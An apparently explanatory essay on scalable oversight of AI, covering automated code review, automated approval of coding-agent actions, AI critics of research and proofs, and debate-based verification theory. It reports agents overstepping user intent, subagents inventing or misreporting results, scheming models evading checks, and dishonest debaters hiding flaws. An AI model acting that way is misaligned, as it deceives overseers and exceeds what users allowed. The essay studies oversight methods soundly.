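People appear to be paying less attention to code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on others. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, roughly the same share as before. They may have commented less because they read less closely,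 or because an AI reviewer had already made the obvious comments.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have looked at them without leaving a comment.

Some companies now choose which code changes people review. Anthropic's commercial reviewer doesn't approve pull requests, but inside the company some approvals are automatic. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. For other code, people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards risky changes. New AI reviewers start with a trial period in which a person approves their comments, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them.

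Acceptance rates don't measure how often an AI reviewer misses problems. People can estimate this by checking a sample of the work it approved, but only if they can spot the problems themselves. In the programming experiment with silent defects, people often failed to notice problems that the supplied checks had missed.

### Replacing the person who approves

A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can affect, and asks the user before acting outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a system that hands this decision to a second agent, which considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely consequences, then approves or denies the action.

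OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex takes 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Of the remaining 720, Auto-review approves 713 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so the user has to decide only three times instead of 720.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks what users would allow, but a system that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI tested safety separately, on synthetic cases in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. Auto-review denied 90.3% of these actions.

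Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that nobody should see it as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. They say that risk needs other methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. The 90.3% figure is therefore evidence about agents that overstep while trying to help, and doesn't carry over to a system that works against its checks.

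Synthetic cases may also be easier than real ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system for the company's own coding agent. The system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out confidential data, but 17% of 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the two sets contain different kinds of harm and 17% of 52 is only about nine cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

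A quick first filter missed only 6.6% of those 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in ordinary use. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, cut the wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic writes that the two-stage system is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

Most human review of these requests isn't careful, however. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent, and the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

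The check blocked 800 commands that people had approved and would have allowed only six that people refused. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a tired human adds almost nothing in this setting.

The setting favoured the machine, since Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose. But real users also approve 97% of such requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they don't simply accept everything. They seem to pay attention when a question is worth their time and stop paying attention by the fiftieth request to run a routine command. The experiment makes a good case for automating that kind of approval, but it is much weaker evidence about people who review a few important decisions with an AI critic's help.

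### Whether any of this is scalable oversight

Trębacz presented OpenAI's code reviewer as "scalable oversight in practice". A year later, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Both can be right because they define scalable oversight differently.

Trębacz's goal is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. The threat is that AI may write more code than people have time to check. A reviewer that points a programmer to the few lines worth reading therefore helps even if the programmer could have understood every line, and OpenAI clearly uses such a reviewer daily.

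Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions of scalable oversight. The first, from 2016, concerns using limited human oversight effectively to align models during training. The second, from the 2022 sandwiching paper by Bowman and colleagues, concerns supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. A tool that comments on finished code doesn't obviously meet the first definition, though Trębacz hopes that its use will also supply training signals. To meet the second, it would have to help people judge work that they couldn't judge well even with plenty of time. None of the deployment figures show that it does, and in Trębacz's own example an hour's study was enough to settle who was right.

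Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand, and they know of no research on scaling human oversight to that much output. They propose that independent auditors question developers about their own work without AI assistance, and halt the work if nobody can explain it.

Auto-review is hard to classify even under Trębacz's broader definition. It lets one person run far more agents and may well stop more accidents than that person would. But it does this by making nearly all the decisions itself, without improving the person's own ability to verify what the agents are doing.

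## Work for which nobody holds the answer key

When a programmer and an AI reviewer disagree about a bug, somebody can usually settle it by studying the code for long enough. A lot of the work that people hope to hand over to AI systems isn't like that. The limitations that McAleese and colleagues listed for CriticGPT, such as bugs spread over many lines, cover only part of it. The tasks that the comparisons leave out are hard for at least five different reasons:

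- An error can be spread over many places. A medical paper may describe 40 patients in its methods and 38 in its results, and neither number looks wrong by itself.
- The error can be an omission. A study that never justifies its sample size may not contain a single false sentence for a critic to quote.
- The work can be very long. An AI agent that runs hundreds of experiments over six days produces more files than a reviewer will read.
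- Experts can disagree, for example about which open problems in a field matter most, or whether an AI system is safe enough to release.
- The result can be beyond every available expert, as with a proof that specialists can't follow.

With enough time and funding, a team could build an answer key for a long project, or for a paper with contradictions and omissions. More time helps much less when experts disagree or can't follow the argument. There is less evidence on all of these cases than on short programs, and some of it comes from models that are now a year or two old.

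### Contradictions and omissions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares four models from 2025 with medical and scientific specialists. The comparison uses 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people, a question on which published findings conflict. For each paper, three specialists and all four models answered the same questions about its evidence and limitations.

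Nobody knew the right answers, so the researchers tested whether adding a model to the three specialists lowered the group's agreement. Adding GPT-5 made no significant difference overall. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered agreement, partly because it was more lenient in judging whether a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer.

Comparing a model with three specialists is a sensible way to test whether it can stand in for one, but it can't show whether the specialists are right. If all three miss a flaw, a model that also misses it will match them better than a model that notices it.

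The written answers show better what models miss. The researchers merged the three specialists' answers to each question and compared the result with each model's answer. In 67 of 75 answers, GPT-5 left out something the specialists had mentioned. In 62, it added something the specialists hadn't mentioned but the paper supported, and it made nothing up.

Many of the omissions were minor, but those about methods were more serious. Models sometimes failed to comment on the sample size, and they were less likely than the specialists to point out possible errors or missing information. They also had persistent trouble finding contradictions within a full paper. A single trainee, in discussion with the team, prepared the reference answers on contradictions, so we can't tell from the study whether the specialists would have done better.

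The specialists' answers also differed from one another. Their answers about methods and limitations overlapped least, mostly because the specialists made different valid points. So one specialist's list is an incomplete answer key, like a list of planted bugs.

But two partial lists can give a rough idea of how much both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real flaws, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so they probably find about half of all flaws, and the total is about

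$$\frac{12\times10}{6}=20$$

Together they have found 16 flaws, which leaves about four still to be found. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. The method requires someone to confirm each reported flaw, but it doesn't require anyone to know the full list.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things. In the cancer study, the models' written answers overlapped with each other much more than the specialists' answers did, so two models make a bad pair. A model and a specialist should make a better pair, because their answers overlapped only about as much as those of two specialists.

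### Six days of research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on much longer work. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data differ from what a model has learned to expect. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results like conference submissions.

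The agents did all the engineering with almost no human help. They fixed problems with rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They objected mainly to badly chosen data and experiments, unclear writing, and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents also had critics, including a separate model instance that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues compared eight core criticisms by the human graders with the closest passages in the agents' final self-reviews, and most match. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, objected that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no signal could work. The AI reviewer had likewise written that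 a null result from six hand-designed statistics didn't establish that no signal could work.

Some of the matches between human and AI criticisms are loose. On the personas paper, the human criticism was that the training data were small and poorly justified, while the AI reviewer objected that the experiment's outcome was close to true by definition. Still, the AI reviewer missed less than the quality of the papers might suggest.

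It did much worse at showing which flaws mattered. It listed the most damaging objections alongside many minor ones, and it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that people rejected outright. The agents treated all the objections as similarly important and responded to fundamental ones by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

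A critic that finds 19 smaller problems in a project but misses its flawed premise would score well on recall against a list of known flaws. Yet fixing those 19 problems would achieve very little. An expert reading the critique would probably see that, but a non-expert might not.

The critic's accuracy is also hard to judge, because both papers were bad and a critic that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem, since its drafts were also poor and its reviewer also rejected them. Two research questions are also a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

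The agents' checks worked better on small claims. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent, a helper that the main agent had started, invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its subagents, caught all five. A checker can see whether a reported number matches the experiment behind it without knowing the answer to the research question. The five cases are only the ones the researchers noticed in the logs.

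### When experts disagree

Even experts' verdicts on finished research are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. People and models also tend to criticise different things. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human and model reviews of papers submitted to another conference and found that people more often raised higher-order weaknesses, while models set out their arguments more explicitly.

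Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, measured this kind of disagreement on literature reviews. They asked 105 researchers to compare pairs of reviews on AI topics they knew. People and nine AI systems wrote the reviews, and the researchers were not told which writer had produced each one. A Qwen3 model then judged 500 of the pairs. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the model and the researchers ranked the writers identically, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

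| Question about the two reviews | Rank correlation, judge and experts | Judge agrees with experts on a pair | Two experts agree | Two model judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which covers the literature better? | 0.55 | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Which supports its claims better? | 0.44 | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Which has the better structure? | 0.47 | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Which suggests better research? | 0.43 | 62% | 56% | 74% |
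| Which is more useful overall? | 0.47 | 61% | 86% | 75% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model judge is better at coverage, which resembles checking a list, than at synthesis. The rank correlations partly support this, but on individual pairs the judge did no better on coverage than on structure or suggestions. The judge's scores aren't strictly comparable with the experts' agreement, because the judge got half credit whenever the experts had no preference.

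The judge's biggest mistake was ranking the human writers eighth out of ten. Experts ranked them first overall, and AI systems won only 23% of the decisive comparisons against them. The experts' and the judge's published overall rankings of the nine AI systems differ only in the order of two neighbouring pairs. In both pairs the judge, itself a Qwen model, placed a Qwen system higher than the experts did, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that judges favour models similar to themselves.

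So this judge could tell better machine-written reviews from worse ones, but it failed to recognise what made the human ones better. A developer who relied on it would see each new system improve on the last and wouldn't notice that all of them were still worse than people. A second model judge might not help much. When asked which of two reviews supported its claims better, two model judges from different companies agreed 75% of the time, while two experts agreed only 56% of the time.

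The experts mostly agreed about which review they would rather use but often disagreed about its strengths. In the CriticGPT study, by contrast, there was more agreement on the planted bug than on overall quality. For literature reviews, a fairly reliable answer key seems possible for the final verdict but not for many of the specific faults a critic would write about.

Experts' verdicts can also improve the judge. When Zhao and colleagues showed it examples of expert verdicts on similar reviews, along with research gaps that human writers had identified, its rank correlation with the experts on overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. This is probably the best evidence that a model can learn to judge work that has no objective answer key. But the judge learns the experts' preferences, including any mistaken ones, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it could favour fashionable topics and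 conventional styles.

A single legal case can involve both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the qualifying exam for the Polish body that decides disputes over public contracts. In preparation, they tested models on formal questions, such as whether an appellant had notified the public body. GPT-4.1 averaged an F1 score of 97.3% on such yes-or-no questions across 101 cases that a researcher had checked.

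The written exam required a reasoned judgment on a new case, and the official committee failed all three models. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, mark the answers by the official criteria, and its marks often differed from the committee's. The comparison covers only one case and three models, so it provides little evidence about current critics. It does suggest that written criteria don't remove the need for judgement in marking. Of the 100 points, 30 were for using the right legal provisions and another 30 for analysing the facts, and a marker needed legal judgement to award them.

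### Proofs that few people can read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it hadn't released. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Mathematics has unusually clear standards of proof, but these problems were open, so nobody had an answer key.

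About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For these results, mathematicians don't have to trust the model or even follow its reasoning. They still have to assess each result's assumptions and significance, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out.

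An expert also has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Suppose a paper claims that every object with properties A and B also has property C. If the formal version defines A so strictly that no object can have both A and B, the statement is true but applies to no object, and the computer will accept a proof of it. The expert would have to notice this by reading the definitions. That is usually much less work than checking a long proof, so with the computer's help the expert is still needed but has much less to read.

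For the other results, somebody has to read the whole argument. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

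The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because it is unclear how carefully anyone has read the rest. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

The manuscripts are hard to read partly because many are badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior academic finds the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Kirgis and colleagues had a similar problem with their agents' papers and asked for a more readable version. Experts who can't follow a proof today may therefore be able to check it once someone explains it better, without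 becoming any more capable themselves.

The same article reports a critique by GPT-5.6 Sol that called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it as a proof without a complete expert audit. The critique may be right, or it may have dismissed a correct but badly explained proof. A mathematician can do little with such a verdict unless the critic also identifies a specific step that fails.

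### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert but not for several experts together. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be confident that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right.

The method needs multiple-choice questions with $K$ options and one specialist for each option. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is the answer. Usually the specialist says no, which rules out one wrong option.

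A system that chooses the right option always avoids the one that the specialist ruled out. A system that chooses a wrong option avoids it with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$, because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the $K-1$ wrong ones. If the system's accuracy is $A$, the share $q$ of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option is

$$q=A+(1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}\qquad\text{so}\qquad A=(K-1)\,q-(K-2)$$

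If a system avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is $3\times0.9-2$, or 70%, and nobody has to know the right answer to any of the questions to calculate this.

The price is that each judgement carries less information. To get an equally reliable estimate, researchers need

$$1+\frac{K-2}{A}$$

times as many of these judgements as ordinary answers. That is about four times as many for a system that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, but 71 times as many if there are 16 options and the system is right 20% of the time.

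The results follow this pattern. On medical abstracts, Yin and colleagues' method estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8%, compared with 19.4%, and a standard deviation of about 16 points made it nearly useless. Yin and colleagues also used these judgements to guide an automated search for better AI agents, which beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the judgements and how much from the search.

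Yin and colleagues generated the judgements from the benchmarks' answer keys rather than collecting them from real specialists, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists will make mistakes, and these can make a system look much less accurate than it is. Suppose that, on four-option questions, specialists wrongly reject the right answer one time in ten when asked about it. A system that is right 90% of the time would then appear right only about 82% of the time. It would lose points where it was right and the specialists were wrong, which should sometimes happen with a superhuman system.

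The method also estimates an average, so a supervisor can't use it to decide whether to accept a particular answer. It works only if the right answer is among the options. Yin and colleagues suggest using it to debug large software systems, where each engineer could confirm that a fault doesn't come from their own component. But if the fault comes from the way two correct components interact, every engineer can truthfully rule out their own, which leaves no options.

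## The case for optimism: when checking is easier than producing

Optimists about critics rely on the fact that people can check the errors a critic reports, even when they have no answer key and so can't count the errors it missed. In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base, where he would find it much easier to judge a reported bug than to find one. McAleese and colleagues end their CriticGPT paper by calling model critics "a promising start".

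This optimism depends on the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. Computer scientists have studied precise versions of that claim for decades, and their results help explain when a weak judge can check strong work.

### Rejecting an answer and accepting one

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem might come to a dinner, and the host has four conditions:

1. At least one of Ann and Ben comes.
2. If Ann comes, Cem comes.
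3. Ben and Cem don't both come.
4. If Ann comes, Ben comes.

This is a tiny case of what computer scientists call the satisfiability problem. Of the eight possible guest lists, only the one with Ben alone works. The host may have to try several lists to find it. Rejecting a bad list is much easier. If somebody suggests inviting all three, a critic only has to point to condition 3.

With 50 possible guests there are $2^{50}$ lists, about a quadrillion, and nobody knows a method of finding an acceptable one that is fast for every set of conditions. The host can reject a list after finding one broken condition. Accepting a list takes a little longer, because the host has to check every condition, but that is still far less work than searching.

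If we add a fifth condition, that at least one of Ann and Cem comes, no guest list works. A working list would disprove this, but a critic's failure to find one proves it only if the critic has ruled out all eight lists. With 50 guests, nobody knows how to give a short proof for every set of conditions that no list satisfies.

A program is correct only if no input makes it fail. A critic can prove that a program is incorrect by finding one failing input, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is correct. A valid critique can therefore prove that an answer is bad, but an answer may still be bad if the critic finds nothing wrong with it.

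How much the absence of a critique should reassure people depends on the critic. Let $p$ be the share of programs with a flaw, and $r$ the chance that the critic finds a flaw in a flawed program. If people can recognise and discard all its false objections, then

$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{no valid objection})=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)}$$

If half of all programs are flawed and the critic finds a valid objection to 90% of the flawed ones, a program with no valid objection still has a 9% chance of being flawed. If the critic finds one for only 50% of them, the chance is 33%. A valid objection proves that a program is flawed, so people can use it without knowing how good the critic is. To rely on a review that finds no valid objection, they need to know how often the critic misses flaws, and measuring that requires knowing which programs are flawed.

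### Whether checking is easier in general

Examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do are easy to find. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei mentions sudoku and websites like Instagram, which a team may need years to build but which people can check quickly. The website example makes checking sound a bit easier than it is, because a visitor can see within a minute that the photographs load, but not that the site keeps private messages private.

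John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks such examples are misleading. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with another researcher, Paul Christiano, to how easy each expects checking to be. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate a great deal of work to AI systems. Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking is easy comes from a biased sample. The best-known computer science problems that seem easier to check than to solve belong to a class called NP, and a problem only belongs to NP if somebody can quickly check a proposed solution.

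He offers a counterexample in which producing is easier than checking. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

One reply is that a judge doesn't have to accept every possible program. If it isn't clear that a program will stop, the judge can ask for a simpler one or a proof. Leike and colleagues made a similar demand for explanations part of recursive reward modelling. Asking for these works as long as good solutions with understandable explanations exist and the author can't make a bad program look obviously fine.

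Critics are supposed to help with that last problem. It is very hard to verify that a large program is secure, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while a defender has to search everywhere. But it is usually easy to verify a correct claim that a particular line is insecure, because somebody can demonstrate the attack if people doubt it. Defenders of this view have challenged doubters to produce a program with a security flaw that people can't confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Programmers have held contests to write innocent-looking code with hidden malicious behaviour, and laypeople can fairly easily recognise the tricks in some of the winning entries once someone explains them.

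Wentworth replies that people would mostly fail to notice the counterexamples if they existed, because each would be a correct objection that people can't recognise. So the lack of counterexamples is weak evidence. He also points to juries, which often seem unable to tell which lawyer's argument is sound, though they may be unreliable for other reasons.

A better test would look for objections that are hard but possible to confirm. Some might take an hour, others a hundred hours or an expert. Trębacz needed an hour to see that a reviewer's comment on her own code was right, so this difficulty already occurs with ordinary software. Leike's optimism will look justified if the time needed grows slowly as systems improve, but if it grows quickly, people may have many correct objections that they have no time to confirm. The experiments in which people missed silent defects suggest that evidence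 helps a lot in short programs, but they don't measure how the time needed changes as systems improve.

The two sides are also partly arguing about different questions, since checking can be easier than producing and still too hard for the person who has to do it.

### What a weak judge can decide with two debaters

A critic's objection can be wrong, and so can the reply. In a debate, the two sides keep answering each other until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to debate in a zero-sum game. They hoped that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

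Their main theoretical result concerns an idealised judge, a computer program $H$ that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows like $n^2$ or $n^3$ with the length $n$ of the question, say, and not like $2^n$. What such a judge can decide depends on how many statements it hears. With no help, it can decide only the questions that it could answer itself. With one statement, it can check a proposed solution, such as a guest list. With an answer $x$ and a critique $y$ of that answer, it can decide questions $q$ of the form

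$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\;H(q,x,y)=\text{accept}$$

There is an answer that the judge accepts whatever the critic says about it. A person judging with a critic's help is in this position, provided that the critic always finds the best objection.

As far as anyone knows, each further statement lets the judge decide harder questions. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both debaters play optimally, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. It includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves, and counting the primes in a huge range.

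The example of counting primes shows how such a weak judge can manage this. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half, and claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her opponent, Bob, knows the second figure is wrong and challenges it. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second figure again. She claims one in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. Bob challenges theaim for 15 and 16, and Alice has to say which of the two is prime. She says 15, and the judge sees that 15 is $3\times5$.

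The judge only had to check that Alice's figures added up and test one number. A debate over all the numbers up to $2^{100}$ would need just 100 splits.

But the theorem depends on strong assumptions. Bob has to know the true number of primes in every range, and there are far too many primes up to $2^{100}$ for him to count one by one. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes perfect play. Irving and colleagues note that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he can't refute.

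The judge also has to apply the rules without mistakes, which people may not do. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the debate narrows to one logical step containing terms the judge has never seen. Because she has committed to that location, she can't keep moving her objection. A person with basic mathematical knowledge might be able to judge the step by its form. But Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they describe their complexity theory results as "analogies only".

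Later work removed the need for unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a human could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, such an argument can be far too long to produce even when a version that AI systems can follow is quite short. For a large program, the debaters might have to explain every line well enough to answer any possible objection in advance.

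### Flaws that neither side can find

Splitting a claim into parts avoids writing everything out, but it allows another kind of cheating. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

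Prime numbers again provide an example. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. A fast test shows that she is wrong, so both debaters know that the number has factors. But the test doesn't identify them, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If only one is false and he picks at random, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose. Even if he picks correctly, Alice can divide that range into ten more. After five rounds, the chance that he has picked the false claim every time is 1 in 100,000.

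Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. The problem therefore applies to honest mistakes as well as lies, because a system could produce a long argument with a wrong conclusion and be unable to identify the step that fails. The judge can't just reject every argument of this kind, since a correct argument with many difficult steps would look the same.

A critic would be in a similar position if it could tell that an answer was wrong but not where the error was. Saunders and colleagues found signs of this in their summarisation experiments, where models recognised flaws they didn't explain.

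*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial solution in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until a human judges the last one. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction, and loses points if she didn't.

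Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false, so each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that his estimate is too low. If the claim is true, she gains 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. When a human can settle the claim at once, her expected gain is

$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$$

Alice can't locate the flaw either, so she can't exploit Bob's uncertainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can use computing power comparable to hers to produce estimates that she can't tell from the truth on average.

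This makes life harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can cast doubt on many of her claims at once. The guarantee that she can win requires two things. She has to know the correct answer to every subquestion that her argument raises. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then the conclusion must satisfy

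$$P(\text{conclusion wrong})\le\rho\,\epsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the positive studies, so $\rho$ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4%. For a proof of 100 steps that all have to hold, $\rho$ is 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, every time the proof could contain exactly one wrong step, and then the conclusion would always fail.

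If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, the method rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an acceptable drawback, since people should be suspicious of arguments that depend on many imprecise judgements all being right. Rejecting true claims is safer than accepting false ones, but a method that rejected most good research wouldn't be much use.

The method could also be impractical. An honest Alice's guaranteed expected payoff is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of splitting. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, that is 1/256, which would be a weak signal to train on. The theorem's limit on Bob's computing also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Real debates may need much less, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the method is practical.

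The July 2026 revision of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The error came from how they had defined stability. The revised guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over questions, so she might still win on a rare but very important question.

### Checking a model that can't remember the last question

The guarantees in these debates depend on at least one side arguing for the truth. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) object that oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any of their AI models. They look for ways to check a single untrusted model.

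Cryptographers have long had methods for a weak verifier to check a powerful machine it doesn't trust. The theorem IP = PSPACE states that such a verifier can question a single machine about any problem in PSPACE and will almost never accept a wrong answer. This sounds even better than debate because it doesn't require an honest opponent.

Unfortunately, these methods turn each step of a computation into algebra, so the verifier has to know exactly what each step does. Computations that matter for oversight may include steps like asking a person whether a summary is fair, or asking a model what an image shows. The verifier can see the question and the answer but has no formula that connects them. Computer scientists call such a step an oracle. Guan and colleagues explain that the classical theorems do not extend to computations with arbitrary oracles, and that some of these computations cannot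 be checked efficiently. If any one of a million answers could reverse a result, a verifier can't be sure of the result without checking nearly all of them.

Guan and colleagues therefore consider only robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If changing up to 10% of the answers never affects the result, a model that reports a wrong result has to falsify more than 10% of them. A verifier who checks 50 answers at random will then miss every false one with a probability of at most

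$$0.9^{50}\approx0.5\%$$

The model could still cheat by waiting to see which answers the verifier asks about and then adapting its answers. The verifier prevents this by rewinding the model. It saves the model's state once the model has settled on its answers, asks about one of them, then restores the saved state and asks about another. The model doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adapt its later replies to it. The full method also encodes the computation so that the verifier can check a few places to confirm that the model combined the answers correctly.

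Cryptographers can achieve a similar effect by making the machine commit to its answers in advance, but rewinding takes less work. When Guan and colleagues adapted an existing cryptographic system to use rewinding, the machine produced its proofs about twice as fast.

They also tested the method on a simple classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a certain digit. In the largest test, the verifier checked about 80 of 67 million answers and took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation. The machine being checked took about 60 times as long as running the whole computation. Looking up an answer took almost no time in this test, and both ratios should improve with a slow oracle such as a large model.

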